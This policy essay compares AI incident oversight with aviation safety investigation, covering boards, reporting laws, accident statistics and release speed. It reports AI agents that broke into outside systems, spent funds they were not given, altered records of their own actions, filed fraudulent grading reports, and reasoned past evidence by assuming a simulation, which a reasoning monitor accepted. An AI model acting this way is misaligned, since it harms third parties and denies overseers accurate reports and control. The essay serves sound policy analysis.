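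### Proposals for a standing board

The breach led to several proposals for a public investigator. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. METR had documented dozens of other incidents at the major companies, so one inquiry by invitation covers very few of the known incidents.

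In September 2026, Democratic Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. The same month, Arnold and Llerena called for an agency modelled on the NTSB. A bipartisan bill followed in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that the bill was partly a response to a series of technology outages and also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents.

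The emphasis on cyberattacks is narrow for a permanent body, though understandable after the summer's events. The NTSB investigates a crash whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a tired pilot or a bad rule. A board confined to cyberattacks might have no authority over a model that helped someone make a weapon or gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people.

The United States has already tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power. The Biden administration set it up in 2022 to bring together officials and industry experts to study major computer breaches. Its best-known inquiry concerned the theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's servers in 2023. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the attackers got in. It later found no evidence for that explanation, but corrected it only after the board had asked repeatedly. So even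 a board without legal powers can improve a company's account of its own failure. But the board existed only by executive action, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

Congress can also investigate. Its committees have subpoena power, and a House committee uncovered much of what Boeing's staff had kept from the FAA. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats signalled in December 2026 that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules. Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill in the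 Senate by September.

Congressional inquiries depend on which party controls the committee and how long the committee stays interested. Republicans dismissed even the thorough House report on the 737 MAX as partisan. Committees also investigate the incidents that make news, whereas a standing board can investigate less famous ones and notice what they have in common.

### Trade secrets, security and expertise

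Developers would have good reason to worry about a board that could demand their training methods. In aviation, the NTSB sees manufacturers' confidential designs and addresses the same worry by generally keeping trade secrets out of what it publishes. AI companies might still resist, since a training method is easier to copy than an aircraft factory, but that risk justifies strict rules on handling the material, not keeping investigators out. OpenAI let three outsiders read raw transcripts of an unreleased model, and redaction seems to have protected its secrets well enough.

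Security is a harder problem because a full account of how AI agents broke into a company could help somebody repeat the attack, and a board that stored transcripts or copies of dangerous models would attract spies. The NTSB publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the recordings themselves. An AI board could publish causes and recommendations but withhold working methods of attack. Outsiders would then find its conclusions harder to check, so at least a few people from outside the board and the company should see the full evidence.

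The shortage of expertise may be the most serious practical objection. Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and the companies pay far more than the government does. The NTSB, with about 400 employees, fills some of its gaps in expertise by bringing the manufacturer and the airline into the investigation. Their engineers explain the aircraft while the board's staff remain in charge, and the board excludes their lawyers and insurers. Boeing therefore helps investigate crashes of its own aircraft. This arrangement is risky, as the FAA's experience with delegation illustrates, but the board can check a company's claims against the wreckage and the recorders.

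An AI board would need fewer specialists than a regulator that approved every model, because it could choose a handful of incidents to investigate each year. It would also need AI systems that could be used for the work and had no part in the incident. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). The company switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

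### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A federal board also needs some independence from the sitting government. Congress traditionally provided it by letting the president dismiss members of certain agencies only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. The justices held, by six votes to three, that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will. They overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which independent agencies had relied.

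The NTSB was already part of this dispute. President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason. Brown sued, and his lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) argued that Congress may protect the members of expert bodies that do not wield substantial executive power. While the case continued, the Senate confirmed a replacement, John DeLeeuw, by 50 votes to 45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). In March 2026 Trump also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member. Fortune (2026) reported that this left the five-seat board evenly split between the parties, with one seat for Trump to fill.

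The Supreme Court left some room for Brown's argument. It declined to define the limits of executive power and accepted that not every office Congress creates has such power. As an example, it cited a passage from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that treats powers to investigate and inform as similar to those Congress gives its own committees. Most of what the NTSB does is investigate and inform. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, a federal district judge dismissed Brown's case on 31 October 2026, holding that the board's members do wield executive power and that Congress cannot protect them from removal.

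Other courts are free to disagree with that ruling. The NTSB also decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked, which looks more like executing the law than investigating a crash does. An AI board that only investigated and reported would have a somewhat better case for protection, but Congress would be unwise to count on it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but regulates no one, among the agencies that *Slaughter* affects.

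A board can still be useful without this protection. The NTSB keeps its subpoena power, its priority over other agencies and its right to a written reply from the Department of Transportation. It has also continued to criticise the government. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) told Congress that it had made 74 findings and 50 recommendations about the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington. Lawmakers were turning these into a bill that would require the Defense Department and the FAA to act. The board did that work after Brown's dismissal but before *Slaughter* settled the law against agencies like the FTC, so it is only modest evidence of how members will behave now.

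The risk would be greater for AI, because the White House is closely involved with the companies. The president signed the September accord with them, and his administration forced one developer to withdraw its models and delayed another's release. If a model caused serious harm after officials had cleared it, a federal board would have to investigate the administration as well as the developer, and the president could dismiss the board's members for doing so.

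Congress could instead put the investigators under its own control, as it does with the Government Accountability Office. These investigators would probably need new powers to demand records from private companies, and would face some of the same complaints of partisanship as a committee. The president could not dismiss members of state boards either, but those boards might struggle to hire enough experts. A private group like METR already has some of the experts, and the president cannot fire them, but a developer can refuse them access.

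## Public safety records and harms that may not be seen

An investigation can explain why one aircraft crashed, but only a record of many flights can show whether a type of aircraft crashes too often. The people who keep this record must use a shared definition of an accident, and they must also count the flights on which nothing went wrong so that they can calculate an accident rate. The record is more useful if it includes near misses, because these are more common than accidents and people can learn from them without anyone having died.

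Aviation has all of this for airliners. For frontier AI, companies, researchers and journalists compile lists of incidents under different definitions. These lists seldom give a figure for exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened.

### How aviation counts accidents

Boeing has published a yearly count of accidents to commercial jets since 1969, covering its competitors' aircraft as well as its own. The latest edition, *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), lists 36 accidents in 2025 over 33.1 million departures. Six aircraft were damaged beyond repair and 83 people died. Since 1959, commercial jets have had 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures.

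As a manufacturer, Boeing has an obvious interest in how it counts crashes, but its definitions largely follow those of the NTSB and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, according to a guide to the series, *Boeing Annual Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*. Boeing calculates accident rates per departure because accident numbers correlate more closely with departures than with other measures of flying. Outsiders can also check individual entries against investigators' public reports.

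Even so, definitions affect the result. Boeing leaves out hijackings, sabotage and military action, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes, and also Soviet-built aircraft, because it lacks data on their flights. The latest edition gives the 787 a perfect record, although an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. Boeing omitted that crash because an ICAO group still classed it as "unknown or undetermined". The document discloses this in a note, but the table of rates alone would suggest that no 787 had ever crashed.

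### The accident rate of the 737 MAX

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, the aircraft had crashed fatally twice in what is usually estimated as about half a million flights, or about four fatal crashes per million. According to Statista's *Number of commercial jet fatal hull loss accidents worldwide*, the MAX had made fewer than one million departures by the end of 2020, so the rate in March 2019 must have been above two per million.

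The table compares this with the earlier 737s. It counts crashes that killed people and destroyed the aircraft. The numbers come from Boeing, except for the third column's figure for March 2019.

| Aircraft | Fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200, to the end of 2025 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300 to -500, to the end of 2025 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900, to the end of 2025 | 11 | 0.08 |
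| 737 MAX, to March 2019 | 2 | About 4, and certainly more than 2 |
| 737 MAX, to the end of 2025 | 2 | 0.27 |

The MAX crashed about 50 times as often as the model it replaced if its rate was four crashes per million flights, and 25 times as often if the rate was two per million, the lower limit.

After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, it was very hard to believe that the MAX had merely been unlucky, even though two crashes are a small number. If it had been as safe as its predecessor, half a million flights would have produced 0.04 fatal crashes on average. The probability of at least one would have been about 4%, and the probability of two or more about 1 in 1,300. Someone with only these figures could still have blamed chance after the Lion Air crash, the first of the two.

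By the end of 2025, the MAX had made roughly 7.4 million departures with two fatal crashes, and its rate had fallen to 0.27 fatal crashes per million departures. That average combines flights from before and after Boeing corrected MCAS, so it understates how dangerous the original design was. Anyone can use the flight dates to separate the two periods.

### Near misses and confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a hill, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Within two years the FAA had set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), partly so that airlines could learn from each other's near misses.

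Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system for the FAA as a neutral third party (Croxton, Robusto et al., *Message Incoming*, 2024). NASA removes names before it publishes a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

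Companies share data with the government on similar terms. Warren Randolph, the acting head of aviation safety at the NTSB, told an industry meeting in November 2026 that this sharing depends on trust, and that organisations needed protection from enforcement action before they would take part. Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) also reports his view that sharing information has helped lower the fatal accident rate in general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

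Voluntary reports cannot show how often near misses happen, because nobody knows what share of them people report. They can show what kinds of things go wrong, but only if someone describes the event properly. The crew who encountered the MCAS fault the day before the Lion Air crash did not describe it properly, and the next crew took off without that warning.

### The lists of AI incidents

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehavior by its models. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

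Many of these cases would count in aviation as near misses or minor incidents. In one, an internal model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

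OpenAI decides what belongs on this page. On 16 September it announced a disclosure framework covering unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The definition is fairly broad, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it, but the commitment is voluntary and other developers need not make it.

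Outsiders also keep lists, such as METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases of agents acting clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it tried to deceive people. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a broader monitor of AI incidents and hazards, based on news reports. An AI system writes the monitor's explanations of how it classifies events. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the event as an "incident" because harm had occurred. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies the event as a "hazard", although the company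 had only warned about its future models. Aviation's accident statistics would not include such a warning.

Croxton and colleagues complained in 2024 that such databases depend mainly on the media and probably capture a small fraction of what happens. This has partly changed in the past year, since many of the most informative cases now come from the developers. But a company that searches its files thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI's 19 cases therefore do not establish that its models misbehave more often than other developers' models.

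It is also unclear what should count as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and people generally treat it as a single event. Anthropic counted four test runs as one incident because all four attacked the same company.

Exposure is even harder to measure. Anthropic is unusual in having published figures that allow a rough calculation, but the result means little. In July 2026 it searched 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions into outside companies, or about 21 per million runs. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four, or about 0.008 per million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the company had added a vast number of transcripts in which a model had little opportunity to break into anything. The 737's accident rate counts only 737 flights, but AI has no agreed rule about which uses of a model belong in the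 total.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 and the EU's rules require developers to report some incidents to officials. Under the California law, a developer generally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026).

These deadlines apply only to a critical safety incident, which SB 53 defines in four ways:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
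- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last of these can cover a near miss. The others require somebody to have suffered harm.

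SB 53 did not cover the year's best-known AI incident, the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the law did not cover the later cases at Anthropic and Meta either. The law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. The fourth definition arguably applied, because some of the agents altered records of their own actions and aimed to deceive a grader, but the state evidently read it differently.

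A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But a threshold that exempts an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is too high for a system meant to give warning. Developers must report deaths that the public would probably hear about anyway, but they don't have to report most of the intrusions that would otherwise stay hidden from the public.

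The EU's Code of Practice is broader. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about Hugging Face. These reports go to officials, so they don't directly add to the public record. California's reports are also confidential, though from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

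In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara treats the Hugging Face breach as proof that these duties have gaps. Kara wants developers to be required to preserve specified data and to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, governments would check that developers fixed what had failed, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

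Kara also proposes trying out safe harbours, meant to encourage early and frank reports by giving some legal protection to companies that come forward. Croxton and colleagues have the same aim but propose a voluntary scheme, with a national reporting hub in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This federal agency does not enforce rules against AI companies, just as NASA does not enforce aviation rules. They put the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

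A reporting system like ASRS may be difficult to create for AI companies. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because thousands of others could have made the same mistake. There are only a few frontier developers, so a detailed account of an incident would often reveal which one it came from. Confidential reporting might suit individual employees better, provided the law protected them from retaliation. For companies, a duty to report combined with limited protection from penalties seems more realistic than a promise of anonymity.

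### Five ways a harm can stay out of the record

Reporting duties help only with incidents that a developer knows about. A harm may stay out of the record, first, because nobody detects it, and Anthropic's intrusions are the clearest documented example.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it checked its own files in July. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking ability in exercises built by an outside firm. It told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm had left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One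 of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that company to get further into the company's systems.

These intrusions began in April. Anthropic started its search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was already in its files but nobody had looked for it. Neither of the two victims the company reached first had noticed anything.

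The search also missed a fourth intrusion, made in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was found in August, after Anthropic discovered that some transcripts it had left out also came from tests with internet access. When the company disclosed this intrusion in September, it also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. It now thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. Incident records therefore need later corrections to the causes as well as the number of incidents.

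A developer may also detect an incident and decide not to disclose it. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI learned of this but did not publish it. After outside researchers did, the company explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Similarity might be a sensible reason to leave an incident out of a press release, but a safety record has to include repeated events to show how common they are.

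SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. So outsiders can sometimes discover what a company has kept quiet. In August, Freedman and Hadfield had argued that no independent institution would have found the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins if the companies had said nothing. They are probably right about Anthropic's, because the victims had noticed nothing. But the wiki kept a public history, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident that a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders have the best chance of discovering an incident when an agent leaves public traces or when they are running the model themselves.

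Other harms reach the record late. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September the company emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff saw the message the following afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

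The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. If the agent had accessed them, the people affected would have gone almost three months without a chance to protect themselves. A reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of a breach could have shortened only the last month or so of the delay.

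People can also notice a harm without being able to connect it to a model. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before the public learned whose agents had carried it out. Similarly, the registry's security systems automatically removed Anthropic's malicious package before Anthropic knew that its model had written it. In both cases, the developer later disclosed the connection. A case in which nobody ever did would appear in the records as an ordinary cyberattack, so the lack of confirmed examples is unsurprising.

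The link between a harm and an AI model is likely to be weakest when a person gets help from the model and then acts alone. Police who arrest someone for making a poison may never see the conversation in which a model explained how. If the person ran an open model on a private computer, the developer would have no record of it either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agents use. GovAI's brief recommends more reliable ways to identify which agent did something. Both measures would help with agents that run on a company's servers, but much less with open models.

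Finally, a harm may be spread so thinly over many people that none of them can recognise it. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users gave slightly bad medical advice, which raised each user's risk of dying in a given year by one in a million. The advice would cause about a thousand deaths a year, nearly three times the combined toll of the two MAX crashes. But millions of the users would die every year anyway, and no family or doctor could tell which deaths were due to the chatbot.

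That example is invented, and nobody has documented a fatal harm of this kind. The nearest evidence concerns much milder problems. OpenAI used AI systems to examine conversations in which users' mood had worsened, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for how models should behave. Some of the breaches seemed imperceptible to the users. A thinly spread harm would produce no incident to report, so to find it researchers would have to compare large groups of people who used a model with similar groups who did not.

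### What silence proves

If the public hears of no serious failure in an airliner or an AI model, that is some evidence that none has happened. The evidence is stronger when a failure would have been likely to become public.

Let *p* be the probability of a serious failure as someone judged it before waiting for news, and let *d* be the probability that such a failure would have become public by now. If no news has come, and there are no false alarms, the probability that a failure has happened anyway is

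*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If the initial probability of a failure, *p*, is 50% and failures become public 95% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the probability to 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5%, which is strong reassurance. If failures become public only 30% of the time, the probability is still 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%, so hearing nothing provides very little reassurance.

| Chance that a failure becomes public | Probability of a failure after silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
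|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 29% | 4% |
| 30% | 41% | 7% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often serious AI failures become public, which would be hard to do because hidden failures are missing from the data. The 95% figure is meant to approximate the share of airliner crashes that become public, although the true share for fatal crashes of large jets must be very close to 100%.

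Before July 2026, Anthropic's routine checks had caught none of the four intrusions by its models that it now knows about. Its first special search found three, and a second search found the fourth. Four incidents are far too few to calculate a rate, and Anthropic has changed its monitoring and may do better now. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the company's silence in June that its models had not broken into anything.

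Public records can also lag behind events. Three of the four cases that OpenAI added to its page in October had happened in June, but the company did not learn of them until August or September. At the end of July, therefore, the absence of news about June was very weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong that month.

If each search has a 30% chance of finding a failure, it takes eight or nine independent searches that find nothing to match the evidence from a single clean search with a 95% chance. Searches are often not independent, so even a long period without reported harms may be weak evidence of safety. If nobody keeps the logs that would show a harm, every search of the existing logs will miss it.

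The most serious incidents may also be the least likely to be discovered. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three main intrusions. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most. The model had concluded that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this sort of behaviour in Anthropic's tests. That is encouraging, though Anthropic designed those monitors after learning what to look for.

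### Hidden faults in aircraft and obvious harms from AI

A defender of AI companies could object that the faults in the 737 MAX were hidden too, despite aviation's excellent records. The aircraft carried passengers for seventeen months with a dangerous version of MCAS before its first fatal accident, the Lion Air crash.

The objection is correct, as the same calculation shows. Suppose a faulty aircraft crashes four times per million flights and every crash becomes public. It would still have a 67% chance of completing its first 100,000 flights without a crash. After such a record, someone who initially thought the aircraft was 50% likely to be faulty would lower that estimate only to about 40%, almost the same as for the AI model whose failures become public 30% of the time. Lowering it to 5% would take about 750,000 flights without a crash, more than the MAX completed before its first crash.

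Regulators cannot use a public record of crashes to certify a new design as safe, and the absence of reported crashes is weak evidence at first. But the number of flights shows how weak that evidence is and when it will become stronger. After a crash, investigators also know that something has gone wrong and where to look. The Lion Air crash revealed the danger of MCAS within days, although the FAA's response was too weak to prevent a second crash. By contrast, Anthropic's models broke into one company in January and three more from April onwards, and the first intrusion did not help anyone prevent the later ones because nobody knew it had happened.

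Some AI harms would be as obvious as a plane crash. If someone used a model to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, people would quickly notice the epidemic or the blackout. The lack of any reported mass killing with AI-designed weapons is therefore fairly good evidence that none has happened. It is much weaker evidence that there have been no failed attempts, since those may leave nothing for the public to see.

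Even when a disaster is obvious, the public record might omit AI's part in it. The wreckage of an airliner identifies its manufacturer, but an epidemic started deliberately would not show whether the attacker had used an AI model, or which one. To find out, investigators would need the attacker's devices or the developer's logs.

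## Release speed and the time needed to learn from failures

Knowing about a failure helps only if somebody can still act on it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had 132 days to deal with MCAS before it contributed to a second crash. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, which is equivalent to about eleven in 132 days. At that pace, an AI developer can replace a model several times before anyone understands what went wrong with it. However, it can also withdraw or change a model much faster than Boeing could repair an aircraft.

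### The 737 MAX timeline

The FAA spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, approving a new version of an existing aircraft usually takes three to five years, and an entirely new type takes five to nine. The dates below come mainly from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

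| Date | Event | Time from the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | Boeing applies for approval of the 737 MAX | 6 years 9 months before |
| 8 March 2017 | FAA approves the 737-8 | Almost 20 months before |
| May 2017 | First passenger flight | 17 months before |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash | |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA orders changes to flight manuals | 9 days after |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA staff estimate the risk of more crashes | 35 days after |
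| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | 132 days after |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 135 days after |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA lifts the grounding | 751 days after |

### What the FAA and Boeing knew between the crashes

The FAA suspected MCAS almost immediately after the Lion Air crash. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in August 2019, told Congress that it had not known the root cause of the crash when it let the MAX keep flying. But his later written answers acknowledged that the FAA had known a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down. When the agency ordered changes to the flight manual in November 2018, it had already decided that the permanent fix would be a software redesign.

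In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS and pilots had only the revised manuals to help them, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years.

The estimate implied a fairly small risk in the short term because few of those aircraft existed yet. The fleet grew from roughly 240 aircraft to 387 between the crashes, so on average it was about 6.5% of its expected size of 4,800. If the full fleet would have 0.5 crashes a year, a fleet 6.5% as large would have about 0.012 crashes in the 132 days between the two accidents. By this rough calculation, the FAA's figures imply a chance of around 1% that a second crash would happen in that time. The exact number depends on how quickly the agency expected the fleet to grow.

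The estimate was probably much too low, although bad luck could explain why the second crash came so soon. FAA staff had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to MCAS. By then, two crews had met the fault in flight, and one had crashed. Neither had seen the FAA's new instructions, so later crews might have been in less danger, but those two flights gave no support to a figure as low as 1%. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations and had not updated its risk assessment guidance in over a decade, the security news site HSToday reported.

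The FAA let the fleet keep flying mainly because it trusted pilots to cope until Boeing changed the software. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". The wait also looked short. On 27 November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that a fix might take "six weeks-ish", and the FAA expected one by July 2019.

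Neither Boeing nor the FAA thought anyone had broken a rule. In a presentation on 17 December, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated one of its analyses of MCAS failures after changing the design, but it still concluded that it had complied with the regulations. The FAA agreed in a draft review in February 2019. That month, Bahrami briefed two leading members of the House committee, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

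The committee could not establish which senior officials knew about the December estimate. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. Meanwhile Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, all with the faulty software.

Even after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA waited for more evidence. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* says the agency's engineers estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the estimate, because detailed flight data were lacking. On 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage indicated the wing flaps were retracted, which is when MCAS can operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. According to CNN (2023), the inspector general found that waiting for detailed data was typical of the agency,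 but called its processes outdated.

The 132 days were therefore long enough to learn about the main fault. The FAA knew about it within weeks but failed to judge how urgent it was. Slower development gives a regulator more time to respond to a failure, but the regulator may still not use that time well.

### How fast AI developers release models

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one model every 12 days, or eleven in 132 days. If the seven weeks began with the first of the four releases, however, the average gap was about 16 days, and at that rate only eight more models would follow in 132 days.

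The choice of period and models changes the result even more. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September on Google's cheaper, faster line of models. At that pace, Google would release about five in 132 days. But its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had not arrived, although the chief executive had said it would come in June. Someone who counted only flagships that summer would have concluded that Google was slow.

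The table applies both of Google's release rates to some of the delays in aviation and AI. The two AI incidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic, so the numbers show only the scale of the problem, not how many models those companies released.

| Delay | Days | New models at the autumn rate | New models at the Flash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent's Medicare breach until OpenAI documented it | Up to 54 | 4 | 2 |
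| First 737 MAX crash until the second | 132 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's intrusion until Anthropic found it | About 210 | 17 | 8 |
| Grounding of the 737 MAX until its approval to return | 616 | 50 | 23 |

### What the ratio of learning time to release time measures

If people take *L* days to learn about a failure and a developer releases a model every *T* days, about *L*/*T* newer models will be out by then. Each is a chance for the developer to repeat the mistake before knowing about it, but the ratio does not measure how often that happens.

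Many new models are modest changes to earlier ones, so eleven such releases would not be comparable to eleven new airliners. Neon scored one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's general index, and its main advantages were lower cost and higher speed. In 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that built on a version from that May, scored better and answered in a different style.

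When models are closely related, a lesson about one probably applies to the others. If Google learned of a serious fault in Carbon, it would have good reason to check Neon for it. But the developer may also have spread a shared fault through several products before finding it. A new model that differs greatly from its predecessor is less likely to have inherited the fault, but studying the predecessor also teaches people less about the new model. A high ratio causes trouble in both cases, for different reasons.

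The small size of a change is also weak evidence that the change is safe. The FAA still describes the 737 MAX as having had "minor changes" from the previous 737, and MCAS was a small part of those changes. A one-point rise on a general index is little help in judging whether a model has become better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers.

The ratio also leaves out how many people use each product. Boeing increased the number of aircraft with the faulty software by about 60% between the crashes, even though it was not releasing a new design every few weeks. An AI developer could similarly release nothing new for months while millions more people began using a flawed model. For a safety decision, how much a product is used before its flaw is discovered may matter more than the number of new models.

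### How fast releases make learning harder

A close launch date can shorten safety tests. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. A test that ends early is more likely to miss what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it. However, a shorter test is not always worse, because better tools let evaluators do more in a day than they once could.

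A developer may also learn about a model's failure only after releasing its successor. In August 2026, Anthropic learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a company in January. Anthropic had released the newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months before this discovery, so it could not influence either release decision.

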